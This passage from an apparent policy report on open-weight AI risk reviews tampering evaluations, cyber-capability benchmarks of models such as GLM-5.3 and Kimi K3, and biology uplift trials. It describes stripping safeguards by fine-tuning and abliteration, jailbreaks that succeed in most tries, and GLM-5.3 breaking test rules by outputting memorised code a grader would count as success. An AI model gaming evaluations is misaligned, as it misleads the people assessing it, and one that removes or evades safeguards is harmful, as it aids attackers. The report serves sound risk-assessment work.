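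The attacker's budget was also an assumption. A limit in the millions of dollars is generous compared with what most criminals could spend, and few of them have anything like OpenAI's training methods, but it is less generous compared with the cost of the model. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, which is also within a seven-figure budget. A lack of expertise, data and money for failed attempts would then be most of what keeps the imagined attacker from building a comparable model. METR adds a case that the study excluded, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result, which a terrorist with no budget could then download.

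Someone with the same budget might also have made the model more capable than the study did. Wallace and colleagues had relatively little specialist data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and gave the model only basic tools. Many of its failures in the hacking tests came from misjudging time limits, ignoring hints or giving up on promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. The researchers took this as a reason to think more training on hacking would not help much. But better software around the model might correct such faults, and they cite earlier work in which systems that divided tasks among several agents did better.

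Despite these faults, the study is more informative than the usual alternative. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates measure a safeguard that further training almost completely removed in the researchers' own test.

### How many developers publish such tests

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls such tests uncommon. Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning study of Inkling is another example of this testing, so the practice has spread at least a little.

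The widest count comes from the American research organisation RAND. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers and testers largely designed existing evaluation practices for closed models, and that these practices miss risks specific to open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches, PE1 to PE4. Their systematic review checks which of these were fulfilled for 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

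These counts overlap somewhat. Casper is an author of the RAND review and the earlier paper, and the Singapore document cites both.

When a developer publishes no report, outsiders have no result to check. The developer may still have tested the model and kept the results private, and the lack of a report does not show that the model is dangerous. For a small model that scores far below older ones at everything relevant, an expensive tampering study might reveal nothing that anyone needs to know. The RAND figures describe how much evidence is available about 37 families of models, and do not show that 36 of them failed a safety test.

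A lack of tampering test results is also not evidence that a model is safe. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tampering tests, developers can make their models look safe with superficial safeguards. A company that reports only how often its published model refuses requests has a reason to train it to refuse more often, even if anyone can easily undo that training.

### Which attacks to try, and how hard

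A developer running a tampering evaluation has to choose which modifications to test, and there is no accepted list. Research has concentrated on fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues name several other changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, including removing parts of the network, compressing it, merging it with another model, and training a second model to imitate it. Researchers have not yet tried these as deliberate attacks on safeguards designed to resist tampering. A safeguard that withstands one attack can fail against another, so a good result against fine-tuning is weak evidence that the safeguard would withstand other modifications.

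Testing every way someone could modify a model is impractical. A single method has many settings, such as how long to train and how strongly each example changes the weights, and the choice of training examples greatly affects the results. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for standardised testing, covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of attack. Running every attack on every model means testing 189 combinations, even without varying the settings. Nobody yet knows which combinations a tester could safely leave out.

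How much effort to assume is just as uncertain. Researchers measure it in training steps (one step is one adjustment of the weights), examples, computing power or money, and these measures are hard to convert into one another. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of tamper-resistant safeguards often claim their methods resist hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while tests by other researchers find that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* repeats the observation but gives both figures in steps.

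The difference between examples and steps matters because one training step usually processes several examples. If each step used 16, then 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, and a claim of "thousands of examples" could describe the same resistance as a finding of "several hundred steps". If both figures are in steps, the inventors' claims are overstated by a factor of ten or more. The concern about inventors testing their own work does not depend on this comparison, because Casper and colleagues also cite studies in which safeguards designed to resist tampering failed when others attacked them. But the size of the gap between the inventors' claims and others' findings is unclear, and an evidence standard that mentions only "steps" would not clarify it.

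None of these units directly measures how much a safeguard hinders an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they consider that unknown too. More broadly, the Singapore document says it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

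These problems also make it hard to compare models. If one developer tests with 500 steps on its own data and another with a million dollars of reinforcement learning, the lower-scoring model may have scored lower only because its attacker was weaker. The gpt-oss study has a similar problem, even though one team did all the work, because it modified one model but not the open-weight models it was compared with. A standard could fix this by naming a common set of attacks and budgets and requiring testers to apply them to the baseline model too, but this would require more computing and encourage developers to prepare for exactly those attacks.

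### Measuring resistance: the filtered-data experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a joint paper from the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and Oxford, is the best-known evidence that a safeguard can survive serious modification. The safeguard it studies is leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

Researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of a set of training data in several stages, then trained a model on the rest. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did, though it also removed many harmless documents. The researchers then fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, to measure how much fine-tuning it took to teach it the removed material. The model withstood thousands of steps, whereas outside testers had found that safeguards added after training withstood several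 hundred.

The researchers chose an attack, increased the effort and recorded when the defence failed. A result in this form is useful for an evidence standard because, unlike a developer's assurance that its model is "robust", it comes from a test that another laboratory could repeat. If that laboratory used the same attack on a different model, it could compare the two figures.

The experiment also showed that the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Fine-tuning would not have revealed this weakness. One method of removing knowledge after training helped, but tampering undid the protection. Since users can add a search tool, testers also need to measure what the model can look up and use. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model, like a person, would be worse at searching a field it knew little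 about, but they know of no direct test on large models.

It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. Casper and colleagues cite a second study, by Liu and others, that also achieved resistance to thousands of steps, and other work where filtering reduced what models knew about biological risks. They think filtering works best when it removes a whole domain of science or engineering, and works poorly on narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Two of them, O'Brien and Casper, also led the original experiment.

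The contrary evidence from gpt-oss is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of that model's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained it and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut, to stop refusing, and the two then did about equally well on biology. But halving some datasets is much milder than removing a subject, and the comparison is poorly controlled because the models differ in many other ways. It shows that this particular filtering brought no easy safety gain. Wallace and colleagues also tentatively infer that attackers may gain little by putting the biology data back, though they list restoring the filtered documents among the things that might have raised their model's scores.

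### An estimate with a budget attached

Suppose Heron's developer now spends $1 million fine-tuning the model for hacking, and the number of tasks it solves rises from 31 to 38. The developer can say that an attacker with the same budget and method would get a model that solves about 38 of these 100 tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% range is roughly 28 to 48. The test does not rule out a score of 50, because someone with better data or tools might reach it.

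How much room to leave for such surprises depends on how the score responded to effort. If Heron reached 37 after the first $200,000 and gained one more task from the remaining $800,000, spending more on the same method would probably add little. If the score was still climbing when the money ran out, more spending might have raised it above 38. METR asked OpenAI for plots of scores against the computing power used when the model answers questions, and OpenAI published them for one evaluation. A flat curve is much less informative about methods nobody tried than about the method that produced it.

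A useful report therefore has to state the budget, the training data, the tools, the number of attempts per task and the attacks that the testers left out. With those details, a government or a rival laboratory can judge whether the test reflects the kind of attacker it worries about, and can repeat the test when a better method appears. If the new result is worse, the weights will still be public. Under a release limit of 40 tasks, Heron's result of 38 leaves a margin of two tasks for everything attackers learn after the release.

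## What tests of cyber capability have found, and how far they can be trusted

Heron and its 100 hacking tasks are invented. In the summer and early autumn of 2026, two government institutes, a rival AI company and a security firm tested several of the strongest real open-weight models, all of them Chinese. Their estimates of the models' cyber capability range from well below that of the best closed-weight models to roughly level with one of them. Part of the difference comes from progress between June and August, and the rest from which tests the evaluators used and which closed model they chose for comparison.

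### Three kinds of test

The simplest test gives a model one short, self-contained problem, such as finding a weak point in a website or breaking a code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 of these narrow tasks and uses 70 for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the 70 by how much experience a person usually needs to solve them. Eighteen suit a technical person with little background in security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field.

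In an exploit-development benchmark, the model is given a known flaw and has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do something its owner does not want. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw.

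The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses ExploitBench too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes 16 flags that a model can capture on the way to a full exploit. A model captures the early flags by reaching the flawed code and crashing the program, and later ones by showing that it can read and write the program's memory at will. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like. CAISI reports the share of available flags that a model captures, so a model can earn a respectable score without completing an exploit.

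The third kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without human help. AISI uses a range called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four sections of a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The model may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

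Long attacks test reliability as well as skill. If a model got each step right 95% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish all 32 steps in about 19% of attempts, because $0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Real models can go back and try again, but small differences in reliability still add up over many steps, so two models that score similarly on short tasks can score very differently on a range.

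### The first results, on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models on hacking. It had chosen two candidates for the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. On the narrow tasks, each model had five attempts at each of the 70 problems. On the range, AISI averaged ten runs. It then looked for the closed models that had done about as well. (Opus and Sonnet are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5.3-Codex is OpenAI's.)

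| Open-weight model | Closest closed models on narrow tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarised these results as a capability lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 well but V4-Pro less well. V4-Pro could not match Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on the cyber range was longer than seven months.

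AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also could not tell why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. A human attacker could more easily keep the plan going for the model than make up for a missing skill.

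CAISI tested GLM-5.2 independently, on its own servers. It gave the scores below, in percent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (flags captured) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hard capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected defenders. It led easily on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on capture-the-flag challenges, so even which closed model is best depends on the test.

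To get a single ranking, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are then $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$, so one model's odds are the same multiple of another's on every task. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A model that trails by 200 points has odds about 3.2 times lower, so it solves 24% of the tasks on which the leader has an even chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is also what AISI found on its narrow tasks.

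A single ability score cannot show that a model is good at one kind of hacking and bad at another. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found such a pattern. GLM-5.2 solved three bounded technical tasks that required several steps and a change of approach after a first failure. It solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own benchmark, although it often got through the reconnaissance or an early break-in. Irregular placed it in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overall, but all three had done better at completing attacks.

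### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI released the results of a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Government testers therefore reported on a leading open-weight model while its developer could still have withheld the weights.

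Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, making it the strongest open-weight model the institutes had tested. But it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. Neither measure is wrong, but a release rule has to specify which one it uses, because Kimi K3 was a clear advance in overall score and no advance in completed exploits.

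In the test "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. The best two closed models had completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

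A single completed run proves that the model can do the task, but how often it would succeed is much less certain. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The rate matters to an attacker, who can run the model repeatedly. At a true rate of 10%, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success.

Further attempts cost little money. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full run of the range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On a real network, failed attempts could also alert the defenders, but "The Last Ones" has no penalty for alerting them.

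The institutes describe the joint test as preliminary, and because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran a narrower selection of evaluations than usual. CAISI's ability estimate for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. CAISI had earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the joint test scored it at 24%. The model had not changed, and the difference is unexplained. It is about a third as large as the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

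### GLM-5.3 and the first complete exploits

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find vulnerabilities, by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model capable enough to justify delaying the release of its weights by two weeks. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which was higher than the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.

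In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was around four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives the study's main figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks drawn at random from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control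 of what a program would run next in 4% of cases, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

Anthropic also had security researchers work with GLM-5.3 on flaws nobody had reported before. In one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. In another experiment, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, used public information about two known flaws, one of them a recently disclosed Chrome flaw, to build a working exploit. The model worked for eight hours, needed 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. All of this happened in isolated test environments.

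These sessions show that GLM-5.3 can contribute to serious attacks on current software, which tests on old flaws could not establish. They are weaker evidence of how much the model contributed. To measure that, similar researchers would need to attempt the same work with an older model or without one.

In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* describes how the model used one compromised application to reach internal services, built alternative routes through the network, coordinated work on several machines, and wrote and repaired its own data-extraction tools. GLM-5.2 had failed on these chains of dependent steps.

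Closed models still did much better. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios were not identical, so these fractions cannot give an exact gap, but the sets would have to be very different to explain the gap between three in 13 and nine in ten.

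### Fifty successes against fifty-six

The comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview attracted attention because Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Fifty successes in 410 attempts is 12.2%, and 56 is 13.7%, so the gap is 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt were independent, the 95% margin of error on that gap would be

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.122 \times 0.878}{410} + \frac{0.137 \times 0.863}{410}} \approx 0.046$$

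or 4.6 points either way. The true difference could then be anything from GLM-5.3 being about three points better to Mythos Preview being about six points better. In the second case Mythos Preview would succeed half as often again as GLM-5.3. The result is good evidence against a large gap on this benchmark. It does not show that the models are equal.

Each model's 410 attempts were probably not independent. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, which suggests that each model attempted each task ten times. Repetition helps show which model is better at these 41 tasks. But people worried about attacks care about flaws outside the benchmark, and ten attempts at one flaw reveal less about those than one attempt at each of ten flaws would.

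The margin of error in comparing the two models depends on whether they succeed at the same tasks. Suppose that GLM-5.3 solves five tasks in all ten attempts and never solves the others. Mythos Preview also solves five tasks every time, plus a sixth in six attempts out of ten. The totals are 50 and 56, as in Anthropic's test. If both models solve the same five tasks, they differ on only one task in 41, and the margin of error for the difference in their success rates on flaws of this type is about three percentage points. If they solve entirely different tasks, they differ on 11, and the margin is about 16 points.

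A table of successes per task would therefore be more informative than another few hundred attempts. It would also show whether GLM-5.3 can exploit a broad range of flaws occasionally or a few reliably, and these two cases would call for different defensive work.

GLM-5.3's advance over earlier open-weight models looks better supported. Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 tasks. If it had been as good as GLM-5.3 was in Anthropic's test, the chance of 41 failures would have been about one in 200. Different organisations ran the two tests, so some of the difference may come from their tools and budgets. Anthropic's internal benchmark also showed an advance, with four successes for GLM-5.3 and none for either of two earlier models. If each model had a single attempt per task, a four-to-none result against one earlier model would arise by chance about one time in eight, but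 luck is a poor explanation when both earlier models scored zero.

The estimate of marginal risk again depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 added the ability to finish some exploits, which the best open-weight models of July lacked. It added little or nothing to the exploit-building ability already available in Mythos Preview, but most attackers had no access to that model.

### Level with Mythos Preview and four months behind

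Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview is consistent with CAISI's estimate that it trails the leading US systems by about four months. Capability lag is the gap between the release dates of comparably capable models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so an open-weight model that exactly matched Mythos Preview in August would be about four months behind. The closed models had improved in the meantime.

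A lag in months does not measure how much worse the open-weight model is today. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it was four months behind closed models on both AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's combined measure. Mythos Preview, a closed model that was already two months old, captured 57.2% of the flags on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The gap in ability was large despite the short lag because closed models had made an unusually large jump in April. If closed models were improving slowly, an open-weight model could be a year behind and almost as good.

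The lag also cannot simply be projected forward. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 came close to doing so on one benchmark. The evidence on multi-stage attacks is less dramatic. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 is the right comparison, GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind on such attacks. AISI also found a longer lag on its cyber range than on its short tasks.

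Open-weight models have lagged the frontier by less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall, whereas AISI put the same model five months behind on narrow cyber tasks. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found a six-month lag overall and a four-month lag in hacking. Z.ai's special training probably explains the smaller lag in hacking for GLM-5.3, since a company can concentrate on one skill. A standard that used the general lag to estimate how long defenders have to prepare would have overestimated that time.

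Preparation time began in April only for the selected defenders to whom Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview. Other organisations had to wait for patches or for access to a comparable model. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but that count doesn't show how many were repaired before August.

### Errors that make a model look weaker

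All of these scores depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. AISI made no special effort to do this with the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommended, but in a compressed format that takes less memory. It checked whether compression had hurt the model's performance by reproducing two of Z.ai's benchmark results. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking, but neither institute did this with the models it tested. Their results therefore apply to the published models and are only a minimum for what a modified copy could do.

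Small changes to how a model is tested can affect its score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which only told the model how to format its answer. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by Semgrep, a company that sells tools for checking code. Systems had to find places where a website hands over another user's records to anyone who changes an identifier in the request. The score combined how many of the real flaws a system found with how many of its alarms were correct. GLM-5.2 got 39%, two configurations of Anthropic's Claude Code got 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's purpose-built system got between 53% and 61%. An attacker who uses a mediocre model with good software may therefore do better than a test of the model alone would suggest.

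Refusals could also lower the scores, because the institutes left each model's trained-in safeguards in place, but in practice refusals made little difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow tasks, but complied after a few repeated attempts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits on ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no obviously criminal purpose. Testing only whether GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests would have made it look much safer than it was.

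Anthropic also tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Its researchers also made a modified copy of GLM-5.3 by abliteration, a change to the weights that suppresses refusals. Kumari reports that the copy still performed most normal tasks. This tampering evaluation found that the model had very little resistance.

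CAISI switched off the US models' usual filters and monitoring to get the capability scores in its GLM-5.2 report. The joint test of Kimi K3 used the same setup. This is the right choice for measuring lag, because it compares what the models themselves can do. As a baseline for marginal risk, however, it understates how much the open-weight model adds, since outsiders normally get the US models only with their safeguards on.

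### Errors that make a model look more dangerous

Cyber ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company. The range "The Last Ones" has no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers deliberately built in a route to the goal. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Results from the range therefore overstate what a model could do alone against a strong defence. They are more realistic for a small business with an old server that nobody maintains, though even there an attacker may not have a route to the goal.

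How much the tests overstate capability is unknown, and the amount may differ between models. An alert defender would hinder a model that succeeds through hundreds of noisy attempts more than one that moves carefully. Adding defenders could therefore change the models' ranking as well as lower all their scores.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability to find unknown flaws if it remembers the original code. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs. A model that remembers the original can find an inserted flaw by comparing the two versions. That would not help it find an unknown flaw in real software, because the version it remembers would already contain the flaw.

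The 80% figure comes from this separate exercise, so it is no reason to discount the three completed attacks. Help Net Security explains that it also includes runs in which memory only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Closed models also draw on memorised code, which may inflate the scores of both open and closed models. The test overstates the ability to discover flaws, but by an unknown amount that is probably well below 80%.

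Cutting off the internet does not solve this. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes a benchmark run in which the company limited the model to essential websites to prevent cheating, but the model could still use what it had learned in training. ExploitBench may have a related weakness, because its flaws date from after 2023 and models trained in 2026 could have read published analyses of some of them. Testers can reduce the problem by writing new software for each test, or by using flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, as Anthropic may have done with the recent Chrome flaw.

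GLM-5.3 also broke rules to get correct answers. In another set of Irregular's tests, it repeatedly output code from memory, which the instructions forbade. A grader that checked only the answers would have counted these attempts as successes. Rule-breaking is a sign of unreliability to someone buying the model, but it matters less in estimating what criminals can do, since a criminal has no reason to care how the model found a real flaw.

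### Small samples and interested testers

Some errors could make the results either too high or too low. All 41 ExploitBench tasks come from one piece of software, V8, and skill with it may not carry over to a bank's payment system or a factory controller. Only eight of the 70 tasks in AISI's set are expert-level, so two unexpected successes would change the result at that level by 25 percentage points. AISI did check that its comparisons held on the full set of 96 tasks with a much larger budget of 50 million tokens per task, which makes a fluke less likely.

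Irregular's count, like Kimi K3's single completion, is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. Completing three of 13 scenarios "at least once" could mean that GLM-5.3 completes those three routinely or that it completed each only once in many attempts. The count can only rise with further attempts, so comparing it with other models' counts is fair only if they had the same number of attempts.

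Nearly everyone who publishes these results has an interest in them. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its report compares a rival's weak safeguards with the strong ones on its own products. Semgrep's own system came out ahead in the company's test. eWeek describes a similar result from Graphistry, whose own software, running Claude Opus, solved 35 of 59 challenges, while GLM-5.2 solved 28. CAISI sells no product, but it is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, and its reports compare US models with Chinese ones.

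Z.ai and Anthropic are competitors, but both gain if people think GLM-5.3 is formidable, because Z.ai sells the model's ability and Anthropic sells models with better protection against that ability. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem. CAISI and Irregular also ranked GLM-5.3 above every earlier open-weight model they had tested, which supports their view. Outside checks have not always supported Z.ai's claims, however. The company had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private benchmark that could not have been in the training data.

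A measurement can be right even if the people who made it have an interest in the result, and measurements of open-weight models are unusually easy for others to check. Any laboratory with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and see whether it succeeds in about 50 of 410 attempts, but it would need Anthropic's permission to use Mythos Preview to check that model's 56 successes.

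## From test scores to real harm: trials with people and records of misuse

GLM-5.3 built its 50 exploits in a test environment, using flaws that someone else had already found. For that ability to lead to real harm, a person has to want to use the model, get useful help from it, and complete steps that the test left out. Uplift trials and records of misuse both provide evidence about what people do with models. In an uplift trial, some people get a model while others have only the tools they had before, and researchers compare how well the two groups do. This can isolate the model's effect, but the participants aren't trying to hurt anyone. Records of misuse describe real attacks, but only those that someone noticed.

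### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most early uplift studies in biology had people plan experiments or look things up, and the few that involved hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants each. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which ran from June to August 2025.

A randomized trial split 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They were given goals but no instructions for five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. The staff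 who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed them. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

On individual tasks, the AI group usually did a little better. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates became statistically clear only when the researchers left out people who had missed too many sessions.

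Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It estimated that a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could do such a task with the internet alone, about 28 could do it with AI. (Both intervals happen to end at 2.62, but the earlier one concerns the whole core sequence and this one a single task.)

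Analysts who choose a method after seeing the data can find patterns that are not there, but several alternative methods gave similar pooled estimates here. The researchers also tracked 22 stages of the work, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the stage, which is consistent with the pooled estimates. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late stage has already passed the earlier ones.

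### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks. If two more in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. The researchers calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result therefore leaves open whether AI made a difference. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

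The trial is much more informative about very large effects. Its designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a survey of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. Taken alone, the AI group's result is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 13%. So under these conditions, fewer than one in five novices could do this work within eight weeks with mid-2025 models.

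Participants worked under easier conditions than an attacker would. They had a stocked laboratory, did not have to combine the tasks into one project, and did not have to conceal their work. Real success rates would probably be lower both with and without AI, but the ratio between the two could be higher or lower than measured, because a model might be more or less useful for the steps participants did not have to do.

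More skilled users might also have benefited more from the models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on its design but had no authority over it. Registration and blind grading made it hard for anyone to bias the main outcome.

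### A larger effect at the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger effect with the same generation of models. They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

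The lowest plausible value in this study is just above the highest plausible value for a typical task in the laboratory trial. The two results are compatible because this study counted correct answers, while the laboratory trial counted finished work. The participants also differed, and some of the 57 already had experience evaluating language models. But an assessor who used 4.16 in a risk calculation as the increase in an attacker's chance of success would be assuming that good advice is enough to succeed, and the laboratory trial suggests that it is often not enough.

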